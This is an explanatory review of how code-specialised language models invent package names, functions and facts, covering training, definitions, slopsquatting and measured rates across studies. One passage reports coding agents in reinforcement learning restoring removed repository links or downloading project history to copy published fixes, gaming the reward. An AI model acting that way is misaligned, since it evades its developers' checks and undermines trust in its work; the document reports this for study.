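# Invented library names and false facts in code-specialised language models, and reinforcement learning that checks claims against sources

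## Background: code models, packages and training by reward

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. After training on enough program code, it can continue programs too. Since about 2021, programmers have used such models to complete lines, write functions and, more recently, build whole applications. Much of that code works, but some of it imports a package that nobody has published or calls a function that its library never had. The same models also give false answers to simple questions about software. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, meaning output that seems plausible but relies on something nonexistent or untrue.

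### How developers make a code model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. For any run of tokens it computes a probability for each token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers feed the network a vast body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity they push down is the loss:

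loss = − Σ log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

A true next token adds about 0.7 to this sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01, so the sum grows most when the model thought the true token very unlikely.

To produce text, the software draws one token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the input and repeats the calculation. It does not look anything up during this process. It generates a package name as a sequence of tokens, each fairly likely given the ones before it, whether the name is real or only resembles real ones.

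Programmers often type in the middle of a file, so many code models also learn infilling. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) split training documents at random points into a beginning, a middle and an end, moved the middle piece last, and trained the model to predict the rearranged text.

A freshly pretrained model completes documents but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant in a stage called post-training. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes two usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues to predict tokens, but on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer people prefer. One weakness of supervised fine-tuning, according to the review,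 is that it gives no explicit signal about which tokens the model must *not* write.

A code-specialised model is one whose training data or later training leans heavily towards program code. A current example is Qwen3-Coder-Next, which Alibaba's Qwen Team built from its general model, Qwen3-Next. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team continued Qwen3-Next's pretraining, a stage that many developers now call mid-training, on trillions more tokens. A large part of these were source code from GitHub, in 370 programming languages. About 600 billion tokens came as whole repositories (all the files of a project together), from which a model can learn how one file depends on another. After supervised fine-tuning, the team trained four specialist versions, for web development, user experience, single questions and software engineering. It then distilled them into one,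 meaning that it trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do.

Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-Coder-Next score almost the same on general knowledge, with 87.87 and 87.73 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. Because MMLU lists the possible answers, it doesn't directly test whether a model makes up an answer when it has no list. The coding model has a higher rating on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site (2100 against 1875), but scored slightly lower on EvalPlus, a set of short programming problems. When the Qwen Team had a model rewrite web documents as Wikipedia-style pages for its training data, the rewrites sometimes contained invented references and web addresses, so the team restricted rewriting to changes that kept the original content.

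In 2023 Rozière and colleagues, at Meta, made most of the Code Llama models by training the general model Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens, of which 85% were code, 8% text about code and 7% ordinary prose. Several earlier code models had been trained on code alone, but Rozière and colleagues found that starting from Llama 2 worked better for a given training budget. In *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026), Cognition, the company behind the coding assistant Devin, described training a general model called Inkling-Small on a few trillion tokens of scientific articles, blogs, code and other text before reinforcement learning. Three weeks later it released a larger model. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), it made that model from Kimi K3, an existing model by the Chinese lab Moonshot, through reinforcement learning alone.

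The label "code-specialised" covers models with different training histories, which matters when somebody blames code data for a model's errors. SWE-2.1, for example, had no extra round of pretraining on code. Code-specialised models are also not always the best at coding. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition reports 41.3 for SWE-2.1 and 47.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, a general model.

### Packages, imports and APIs

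Few programs start from nothing. Programmers publish reusable code in bundles called packages, or libraries, and other programmers install them by name from a registry, a public index such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The command `pip install Pillow`, typed into a terminal, fetches the image-processing package Pillow from PyPI. Four lines of Python then use it to make a smaller copy of a photograph:

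```python
from PIL import Image
photo = Image.open("cat.jpg")
small = photo.resize((200, 100))
small.save("cat_small.jpg")
```

The first line is an import statement, which loads part of the installed package into the program. The other three use the package's API (application programming interface), the functions, arguments and types that a library offers to other programs. `Image.open` and `resize` are both part of Pillow's API, and the argument to `resize` here is a width and a height in pixels. Python does not check any of this until the program runs. If the third line had called `photo.shrink`, it would have looked just as natural, but the program would have stopped there with an error because Pillow has no function of that name.

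The command installs `Pillow`, but the program imports `PIL`. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*, the install name and the import name usually match by convention, but registries do not enforce this. Pillow began as a fork, an independent continuation, of an older library called PIL, and its developers kept the import name so that existing users could switch easily. Several packages can also supply the same import name, and one package can supply several import names, as `attrs` does with `attrs` and `attr`. For most purposes, capitals do not matter in install names and a hyphen counts as an underscore.

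There was no clean way to get between the name a package is published under and the name programs import, so Cannon (2025) proposed in *PEP 794* that packages declare their import names in their published metadata. One of Cannon's examples is the machine-learning library scikit-learn, which programs import as `sklearn`. A later post in the *PEP 794* discussion announced the proposal's approval. In Cannon's draft, the declaration is optional and tools are to treat it as potentially inaccurate, so it only partly solves the problem.

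Counting invented packages therefore requires knowing which kind of name a model has written. A registry search for an import name may find nothing even though the library exists, or may find an unrelated package with the same name. The Python Packaging User Guide warns against blindly installing whatever name follows `import`, because the result may be an unintended or even malicious package.

Retrieval gives a model information beyond what it learned in training. Software fetches documents, such as a library's manual or a registry entry, and places them in the model's input before or while it answers, so that they influence its next-token predictions. This helps only if the documents are right and the output follows them. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, found failures of both kinds in tests of coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools for editing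 files and executing commands. An agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash twice queried a search index that listed outdated releases as the newest. In another run, the lookup returned the latest release of a database connector, but the agent still wrote an older one into the project, "for predictability".

### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score a model's own answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs good answers for the model to imitate. Developers give the model a prompt and sample several answers, which differ because the software draws tokens at random from the predicted distribution. A scoring program or another model gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. The developers then update the parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable, and repeat the process with new prompts.

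For code, the reward often comes from running the program. The Qwen Team, in one part of training, ran each answer against unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code returns the expected result. Factual answers about software need a different scorer. In *CodeSimpleQA*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a code-specialised model on programming questions with known answers and used a language model as the judge. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the known one and 0 otherwise.

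Their method was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Yang and colleagues sampled eight per question. If answer *i* earns the reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four answers to one question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared difference is 0.25, so their average is also 0.25, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.5. Dividing each difference by 0.5 gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Some software divides the sum of the squares by three instead of four, which gives advantages of about ±0.87.) The update raises the probability of the first and fourth answers and lowers that of the other two. If only the first answer had been right,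 its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58 each, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rare.

When every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. This happens, for example, when a model invents the same package name in all eight of its answers and each gets the same score. The choice of prompts therefore matters, and the Qwen Team, in its own reinforcement learning, filtered out tasks that were too easy along with noisy failures. GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token in an answer, so if the scorer overlooks a false detail in an answer that is otherwise right, the update reinforces the false detail along with the rest.

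Without limits, repeated updates could move the model far from where it began, towards odd text that happens to score well. Yang and colleagues use the two standard methods to prevent this. The first, clipping, limits how much an update can gain by moving a token's probability far from its previous value. The second is a penalty, β × KL, which they subtract from the quantity that training maximises. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's current probabilities differ from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and is zero when the two agree. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but lets it learn less from the reward.

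Neither brake ensures that the reward measures what its designers intended. The Qwen Team trained agents to repair real bugs from GitHub projects, and as the agents grew more capable, they learned to fetch the published repair instead of working one out. The team had removed the projects' links to their online copies, but the agents restored the links or downloaded the project history by other means. The team judged it unreasonable to cut off the network altogether because agents have legitimate uses for it, such as installing packages. Instead, it blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a network tool.

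### When a machine acts on the name

That ability to install things makes a wrong package name different from a wrong sentence. People interpret prose and can doubt it, whereas machines execute code, a contrast that Gao and colleagues treat as basic to the subject. An install command with a made-up name normally fails. But an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent, a tactic that security researchers call slopsquatting, and the same command then downloads the attacker's package. Installing the package can be enough to run its code. Installation with pip involves running arbitrary code from the package by default, according to pip's *Secure installs*. npm also ran packages' install scripts automatically until version 12, which blocks them unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Even with scripts blocked,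 a package's code can still run once a program imports it. The install may also happen with nobody watching. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) grades coding tools from level 0, where a developer approves every suggestion before it enters the file, to level 5, where an agent starts work on its own. From level 3 the agent runs package installs itself, under a person's supervision. At level 4 the person approves only the finished outcome, by which time the package may already have run.

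## What counts as an invented name or a false fact

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for nonexistent packages, missing functions, calls that work only in a different version of a library, and false statements in text that is never executed. Their definitions differ, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which errors the study counted.

### Five kinds of error

The errors differ in what is missing or false, and in whether running the program reveals it.

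| Error | Example | What a run reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A package that does not exist | An install command or import for a name nobody has published | The install fails, or Python stops with `ModuleNotFoundError` |
| A missing function or argument in a real library | `photo.shrink((200, 100))` in Pillow | `AttributeError`, or `TypeError` for a made-up argument |
| A call that is valid only in another version | `torch.compile()` in a PyTorch release before 2.0 | `AttributeError` |
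| A false statement about software | "Pillow's `resize` takes the height first" | Nothing, unless someone writes code that relies on it |
| A false statement about the world | A program that treats a mile as 1.9 kilometres | The program runs and gives wrong distances |

In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) count a library error as an invention if the code would work had the imagined function or argument existed. To count such errors automatically, they look for programs that stop with one of four Python errors, the three in the table and `ImportError`. This method is imprecise. If an earlier line left `photo` set to `None`, Python's empty value, then `photo.resize` also causes an `AttributeError`, although Pillow has the function. The method also misses invented functions on lines that the run never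 reaches, because Python raises no error for them.

An `AttributeError` also can't show whether a function never existed or exists only in another release. To find out, someone has to check the library's history and know which version the program will run with. Gao and colleagues, who give the PyTorch example, have a separate category called compatibility for code that is correct in itself but fails in its surroundings. They apply it inconsistently, filing a made-up NumPy function, `np.linear_regression`, under false knowledge but a made-up part of OpenAI's library, `openai.ChatAPI`, under compatibility. A cleaner rule is to count a call as invented only if no release ever had it, and otherwise as a version error.

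### The border with ordinary bugs

Most bugs involve nothing invented. If a user wants a photograph 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model writes `photo.resize((100, 200))`, every name is real but the picture comes out the wrong shape. Miranda-Pena and colleagues also leave out syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, because these errors break the rules of the language and involve no false claim about a library.

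In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) define a code hallucination more broadly, as an explicit conflict between the code and established facts, including the user's request, the surrounding code and knowledge of the world. The swapped width and height would be a hallucination under this definition. One of their examples is a pair of failed programs for a number sequence whose second term, according to the task, is 3. The first program sets that term to 1, which is a hallucination because it directly contradicts the task. The second gets the term right but tries to read a later term before computing it, which they class as a reasoning error instead. They also exclude syntax errors and programs that do only part of the task. A program that works can still contain a hallucination, such as a statement that has no effect.

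Liu and colleagues draw this line because they want to separate failures to recall a fact from failures to reason with it. They see only the finished code, so they treat an obvious conflict as a sign of failed recall. That is sometimes a guess. One model's function for XOR, which should return 1 only when two bits differ, also returned 1 for two zeros. They labelled this false knowledge while conceding that the model might have recalled the rule correctly and then garbled it. Their annotators applied the labels consistently, with agreement scores between 0.76 and 0.96 (1 is perfect), but that doesn't show that the labels identify the right cause.

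A definition this broad changes what a hallucination rate measures. Of the 1,212 hallucinations that Liu and colleagues found in code by GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller models, about 40% contradicted the request and only 26% concerned knowledge of a library or project. Less than 2% concerned mathematics, natural science or common sense. The tasks were to write functions, which gives a model few chances to state facts about the world, so these figures are almost no evidence of how often the same models answer factual questions wrongly.

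### Factuality and faithfulness

A false statement can conflict with the world or with a text the model was supposed to follow. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a factuality hallucination and the second a faithfulness hallucination.

Suppose software retrieves the manual for an old version of a library, but the user has the new version. An answer that repeats an outdated argument from the manual is faithful to its source but false. If the answer instead gives the new argument from memory, it is true but unfaithful, because the manual doesn't support it. Making a coding agent more faithful to its sources would not help if it relies on an index of outdated releases.

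In their 2024 taxonomy, Liu and colleagues recall an older distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. Extrinsic claims may well be true, so a strict check against a document will reject some correct answers. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting unsupported answers, tests separately whether the supplied text supports an answer and whether it is sufficient to answer the question, but neither test establishes that the text is true.

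Package names are easier to check than most facts. Liu and colleagues point out in *PackMonitor* that a registry has a finite list of valid names on any given day, so a program can check whether a name is on it. No such list exists for a statement like "this library is safe to use from several threads". A program usually has to check such a statement against a document, which measures faithfulness to the document and assumes that the document is correct.

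### Hard cases for package names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, define a package hallucination as a reference to a package that "does not actually exist", though elsewhere they also include "erroneous" names. They compared each name with a list of everything on PyPI or npm on 10 January 2024 and counted it as invented if it was missing. They call their rate a lower bound because attackers may already have registered some invented names, which would then count as real, but other errors raise such a count.

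Correct import names are one source of false alarms. To avoid these, Spracklen and colleagues took names from install commands and from asking the model which packages were needed, rather than from import statements. Modules such as `os` and `json` can also cause false alarms, because they come with Python and therefore appear in no registry. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting them as invented inflated invention rates for Python by as much as 9.4 percentage points. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the Spracklen study and found no such modules among the suspect names, but did find import names. An earlier version of that paper listed names that all five tested models invent, but 26 of them came only from correct import statements. Churilov now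 removes names that appear in a table of about 1,157 common import names, unless a model also used the name in an install command. Rarer import names are not in the table and still inflate the count.

Churilov counts a name as invented if no package had that name when the model wrote it, even if somebody registers it later. Within about six months, 25 of 2,282 such names had been registered. A check against today's registry would count those 25 as real, although the models' answers have not changed. It would also miss the most dangerous invented names. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed models recommending a nonexistent package called `huggingface-cli` and published a harmless one under that name in January 2024. From then on, the same bad advice would pass a registry check. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the package had 30,000 downloads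 in three months.

A package may appear after a model's training data ends but before the model writes its name. Such a name is real under Churilov's rule, but invented under a rule that uses the registry as it stood when the training data ended, because the model could not have learned the name from the registry and presumably guessed it. Applying the second rule requires a registry with dates, and Djire and colleagues credit Krishna and colleagues with proposing checks of this kind. Using an old list has a similar effect by accident. Churilov's earlier versions relied on lists from 2025 and counted 161 names as invented even though their packages already existed when the models wrote them. The reverse case, a package that existed during training and has since disappeared, hardly affects the totals. Spracklen and colleagues found 133 such names among 76,489 invented Python names.

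Of those 76,489 names, 6,705 (8.7%) belonged to real npm packages. They still count as invented because `pip install` looks on PyPI, and *PackMonitor* explicitly includes names from the wrong ecosystem in its definition. It is less certain that the model confused Python and JavaScript. npm had 5.1 million packages at the time, compared with 573,000 on PyPI, so a made-up name could match an npm package by chance.

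A package can also exist but be the wrong one. Schipper's *Slopsquatting* (2026) reports that `tabula` on PyPI, checked on 2 September 2026, was a formatter for text tables, last released in November 2012. A programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py`, an unrelated package, so `pip install tabula` installs the wrong package without an error. Security researchers call this package confusion, which *Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) defines as misleading a developer into importing a package other than the intended one.

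However, programs that use `tabula-py` load it with `import tabula`, so `tabula` is an error only in an install command. This complicates a result in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026). The paper's detector looks each name up on PyPI and, if it exists, judges from details such as the number of maintainers whether the package looks suspicious. Half of its 179 warnings concerned names already on PyPI, which Raj and Sahu describe as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But the detector collects names from both imports and install commands, and it consults its table of import names only when PyPI has no package under the name. Of the 90 warnings about existing packages, 54 were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which (apart from the capitals in `PIL`) are the correct import names of well-known libraries. Some or all of those 54 may have been correct code. Raj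 and Sahu chose this order so that an attacker who registers an import name can't avoid the check for suspicious packages, which is sensible for a detector but makes its warnings a poor count of errors.

In the last case, the user supplies the false name. Djire and colleagues put made-up packages into their prompts, which raised the hallucination rate by as much as 45 percentage points. These are induced errors, while natural hallucinations occur without a false name in the prompt. No code can both follow such a request and use only real packages, so the right response is to say that the package does not exist. Ordinary test prompts can induce errors too. Spracklen and colleagues used a language model to write half of their prompts from package descriptions, and one of these is a request for a rate limiter for Flask, a web framework, using "the 'limiter' library". The Flask extension is called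 Flask-Limiter, so a model that uses the short name is repeating a name from the prompt.

### Choosing a definition

The table shows which cases count as errors under four rules.

| Case | Absent on the day of the count | Absent when the model wrote it | Absent when training data ended | Wrong for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct import name that is not an install name | Only by mistake | Only by mistake | Only by mistake | No |
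| Name registered after the model wrote it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suitable package published after training data ended | No | No | Yes | No |
| npm package in a `pip` command | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `pip install tabula` for PDF files | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nonexistent package named by the user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each rule also needs a unit of counting, such as the package name or the answer. Suppose ten answers mention 40 packages, and one of those answers contains two packages that do not exist. If the other packages are all real, the mention-level rate, the share of package names that are invented, is 2/40, or 5%. The generation-level rate, the share of answers with at least one invented name, is 1/10, or 10%. Adding answers that name no package would lower only the generation-level rate.

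For security, it is best to start by counting names that were unregistered when the model wrote them, because somebody else could then claim them. The count must keep names that an attacker has since registered, but should leave out those that no outsider can register. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember supplies a module called `@ember/service` inside a larger package. npm has no package of that name, but only the Ember organisation could publish one. A security count also needs to include some names that an existence check would miss, including wrong but real packages like `tabula`. Churilov found at least 23 suggested names that had once hosted malware.

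A programmer who wants working software needs the right package, which no registry list can identify. Djire and colleagues approximate this with a score called Package Utility. For each task they build a reference set from the package that inspired the task and the real packages with the most similar descriptions. Precision is the share of the model's suggestions that are in the set, recall is the share of the set that the model suggested, and the score is

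utility = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model suggests four packages and two are in a reference set of five, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and the score is about 0.44. Suggesting `tabula` for PDF files should lower the score, although it doesn't change the hallucination rate. An empty answer adds nothing to the hallucination rate but gets a utility of zero. Similar descriptions are only a rough guide to whether a package does the job, and the score doesn't cover versions or function calls. So where tests exist, running the code against them is a better check.

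To study what a model knows, it makes more sense to use the registry as it stood when the training data ended, with prompts that supply no package names and no access to a search tool. Induced errors should be counted separately, because they also depend on how readily the model contradicts a user. The cutoff is imperfect, since a model may have read about a project on GitHub before its authors published it on PyPI. A match with the registry also doesn't prove that the model knew the package. When Schipper wrote a script to collect package names from coding agents' transcripts, its first version mistakenly collected the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries", and all three were names of registered packages.

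## Package names that do not exist

To measure how often a model invents package names, researchers give it programming tasks, extract the package names from its answers, look each one up in a registry and divide the number not found by the total. Their choices at each step can change the result by several percentage points, more than the gap between many of the models they compare.

### From an answer to a rate

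In one of Churilov's examples, the task was to set up software that records how a program behaves while it runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, answered with code that loads two npm packages, `@opentelemetry/auto` and `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. Only the one with the longer name exists. (No outsider can publish the other, because the OpenTelemetry project controls all npm names that start with `@opentelemetry/`.)

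Churilov's program finds such names in import statements and in `pip install` and `npm install` commands. It misses some because it takes only the first name from a `pip` command that lists several and ignores other installers such as yarn. It then discards strings that aren't package names, such as file paths and template placeholders, along with names the registry would refuse, modules that come with the language, and the import names of common packages.

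In November 2026 Churilov looked up every remaining name in two different ways, then repeated both lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as missing only if all four lookups failed to find it, and names with conflicting results went into a separate "unknown" group. Haiku's two lines therefore add two mentions to the total, one of them invented, and the answer counts as one with at least one invented name.

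### Models of 2023 and 2024

The largest count so far is by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. They collected 576,000 code samples, in Python from all the models and in JavaScript from 14 of them. Few samples contained an install command, so the team got most of the package names by asking the models. They showed each sample to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed. Separately, they showed the model the original task and asked which packages would be useful. This produced 2.23 million names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were in neither registry. With repeats removed, 205,474 of these nonexistent names remained.

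The rate of nonexistent package names averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, which were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and 21.7% for the open ones. Open-model rates ranged from 13.63% for the smallest DeepSeek model in Python to 35.71% for the smallest Code Llama in JavaScript. The gap may have little to do with openness itself, because most of the open models had 34 billion parameters or fewer, and Spracklen and colleagues ran them in a compressed form to save memory.

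Asking for package names could also inflate the rate. The request that showed only the task told the model to begin its reply with a package name, so it couldn't answer "none". The `pip install` commands that models wrote unprompted avoid this problem. Totals calculated from the paper's counts show that the open models invented 15.0% of the names in those commands, compared with 18.8% of all their Python names. For the OpenAI models, the figures are 4.1% and 4.5%. The requests seem to have raised the rates somewhat, but they don't explain the gap between the two groups.

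Many of the errors were repeatable. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. The 43% may overstate how often two users would see the same name. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is, and the paper puts the usual default at 0.7 to 1. The main experiment requested package lists at 0.01, where a model almost always picks the likeliest token. If the repeat runs also used 0.01, much of the repetition would be expected.

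Most invented names differed from any real package name by more than one or two characters. Spracklen and colleagues measured this with the Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. For example, `tabula` and `tabula-py` are three edits apart. Of 76,489 invented Python names, 13.4% were one or two edits from the nearest real package, 37.9% were three to five away and 48.6% were six or more.

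Later accounts sometimes treat these bands as explanations of how the names arose. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, reports that 38% of the names were two real names merged, 13% were typos and 51% were pure fabrications. The original paper did not sort names that way, and a count of edits cannot show how a model arrived at a name.

### Five models in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected one answer per prompt, for a total of 199,840. The rates in the table are percentages.

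| Model | Invented, of all mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

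GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst of the five models by mentions but best by answers. It refused almost a third of the prompts, which lowers its rate by answers because a refusal contains no package names. Churilov counts empty replies and replies of "none" as refusals, though these can be correct when a Stack Overflow question needs no code. Excluding refusals, about 3.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's answers contain an invented name, which puts it in the middle of the five. Churilov also ran this model at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so its figures may not reflect its best performance. The differences between GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini in the first column are not statistically significant.

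All five models' rates fall between the lowest in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, and that study's commercial average of 5.2%. But the 3.59% covers only Python. With JavaScript included, GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.76% of its names, slightly more than Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the two studies collected names differently, neither comparison can show whether the best models have improved slightly, though a large improvement would probably be visible.

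The change looks much bigger for open models, since DeepSeek V3.2 has a rate similar to those of its closed rivals. But DeepSeek V3.2 is only one model, and it is far larger than any open model in the 2024 study. Small open models still do badly. In 2026 tests by Djire and colleagues, eight models with no defences added invented 24.7% of their Python package names. One of them, Qwen-1.5b, invented 48,330 of the 100,896 names it produced. Churilov also limits the finding to frontier models.

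Models invented more package names on tasks based on questions and packages that were popular in 2023 than on tasks based on older ones, in both 2024 and 2026. Spracklen and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' training cutoffs. Cutoffs can't fully explain the difference, because Churilov's models are recent enough to have learned about 2023 and still invented 5.44% of names on the newer package-based tasks, compared with 4.79% on the older ones.

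The prompts in Churilov's study have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates of invented names too low. The models also answered from memory. Coding agents that search the registry before writing an install command could do much better, but the study didn't test them.

### How checking moved the rate

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 names that all five models invented. The fourth version, from November 2026, replaces those numbers because Churilov checked the same model answers in a different way.

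For Claude Haiku 4.5, the old method counted 1,394 invented mentions:

| Reason for removal | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed when the model answered | 51 |
| Name that the registry would refuse | 44 |
| Status unknown | 11 |
| Spelling variant of a real package | 1 |
| **Left as invented** | **1,098** |

The rate fell from 4.62% to 3.63%, and import names account for almost two thirds of the drop. The other models' rates also fell by about a fifth, so the ranking by mentions did not change. A fault that affects all models about equally can therefore make their rates inaccurate but still leave comparisons between them usable.

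The list of shared names shrank to 104. Churilov also found that the old figure of 127 was wrong even by the old method, since the stored data contained 139.

Results in other studies depend on different filters. Leaving out the modules that come with Python lowered the average rate in Djire and colleagues' tests from 32.3% to 24.7%, a drop more than five times the gap between Churilov's best and worst models.

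Collection methods may also explain part of why the two studies disagree about which language is worse. Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented package names more often in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%), whereas all five models Churilov tested did worse in Python. Churilov suggests that models have learned npm's plain naming style better than Python's mixture of styles. But JavaScript programs normally load a package by its npm name, while a Python package's import name can differ from its install name. Counting import statements therefore produces false alarms mainly in Python.

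Spracklen and colleagues avoided import statements, but Churilov and two other teams counted them, and all three found a higher rate of invented names in Python. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, found an invented package in 23.14% of Python answers and 14.73% of JavaScript answers. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, examined real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and judged 14.4% of the distinct Python modules and 3.5% of the JavaScript packages to be invented. Churilov removed the common mismatches between import names and package names and still found Python worse, so false alarms probably explain only part of the difference.

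The study of real conversations is valuable because its prompts came from ordinary users, but its percentages are not directly comparable with the others because Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted each different name once. A popular library that appears in 500 answers therefore counts the same as an invented one that appears in a single answer, which raises the share of inventions. They also gave some of the prompts to five newer models and concluded that these invent fewer names. Their figures support this only in part, since the share fell to 47 of 403 names in Python (11.7%) but rose to 21 of 325 in JavaScript (6.5%).

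### From one suggestion to a whole project

A rate of about 4% per mention sounds low, but a project can involve many suggestions. If each has a probability *p* of being invented, and the suggestions are independent, the chance of at least one invented name among *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 20, the chance that all 20 names are real is 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44, so the chance that at least one is invented is about 0.56.

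In practice, suggestions are not independent, and the risk is uneven. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that module names appearing in hundreds of code snippets were never invented, and that most invented names appeared only once. The risk is therefore much lower than calculated for a project built on well-known libraries, and probably higher for one in an obscure field.

### Do code-specialised models invent more names?

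Krishna and colleagues compared six code-specialised models with five general ones, all from 2024 or earlier. They wrote 13 tasks, phrased each in seven ways, and ran every version five times in each of three languages, which gave 455 answers per model in each language. The table shows the average share of answers with at least one invented package.

| | Python | Rust | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
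| Code-specialised models | 30.22% | 31.58% | 18.90% |
| General models | 14.64% | 16.53% | 9.71% |

The code models' rates are about twice as high in each language. But with so few models, the difference was statistically significant only for JavaScript, and not even there once Krishna and colleagues left out GPT-4o. They concluded that the two groups probably do not differ meaningfully.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation. Five of the six code models had 15 billion parameters or fewer, while three of the five general models had 70 billion or more, and larger models invented fewer names overall. Krishna and colleagues say that the pattern holds among models of similar size, but one of their two examples compares Granite-3.0, which has 8 billion parameters, with a Llama model that has 70 billion. The other compares Qwen2.5-Coder with Llama-3.1-8B, which is close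 in size but was trained by a different company on different data.

Comparing models built on the same base is a better test. Dracarys, a code-specialised model that Abacus.AI derived from Llama-3.1-70B, did better than the Llama model, with an average rate of 12.75% across the three languages against 22.78%. Specialising in code may not be the reason, because NVIDIA's Nemotron, a general model from the same Llama base, did better still, at 1.76%. Evidently the later stages of training can change the rate a great deal, whether or not they concentrate on code.

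In a similar pair of models in the 2024 data from Spracklen and colleagues, Code Llama 34B invented 21.15% of its Python package names, and a version trained further on Python invented 20.97%. This suggests that further training on code has little effect on how often a model invents package names.

### Rust crates and Go commands

Most of this research covers Python and JavaScript, but models also invent package names in other languages. In Rust, a language for systems software, packages are called crates, and most come from the crates.io registry. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) extracted 48,494 crate references from code by six models and found no matching crate for 22.23% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.90%. Churilov's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Python was 5.64%.

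The threefold higher error rate measured for Rust probably overstates the problem. Zheng and colleagues report that 45.47% of the errors were real modules, mostly parts of Rust's standard library, that the code had treated as separate crates. Some of this code may have been correct, because the extraction program takes the word before a double colon as a crate name, and Rust also puts a double colon after ordinary types, as in `String::new()`. Of the ten most frequent "invented" crates, four are the names of standard types and five are such names with a stray t in front, perhaps because the program misread `\t`, the code for a tab.

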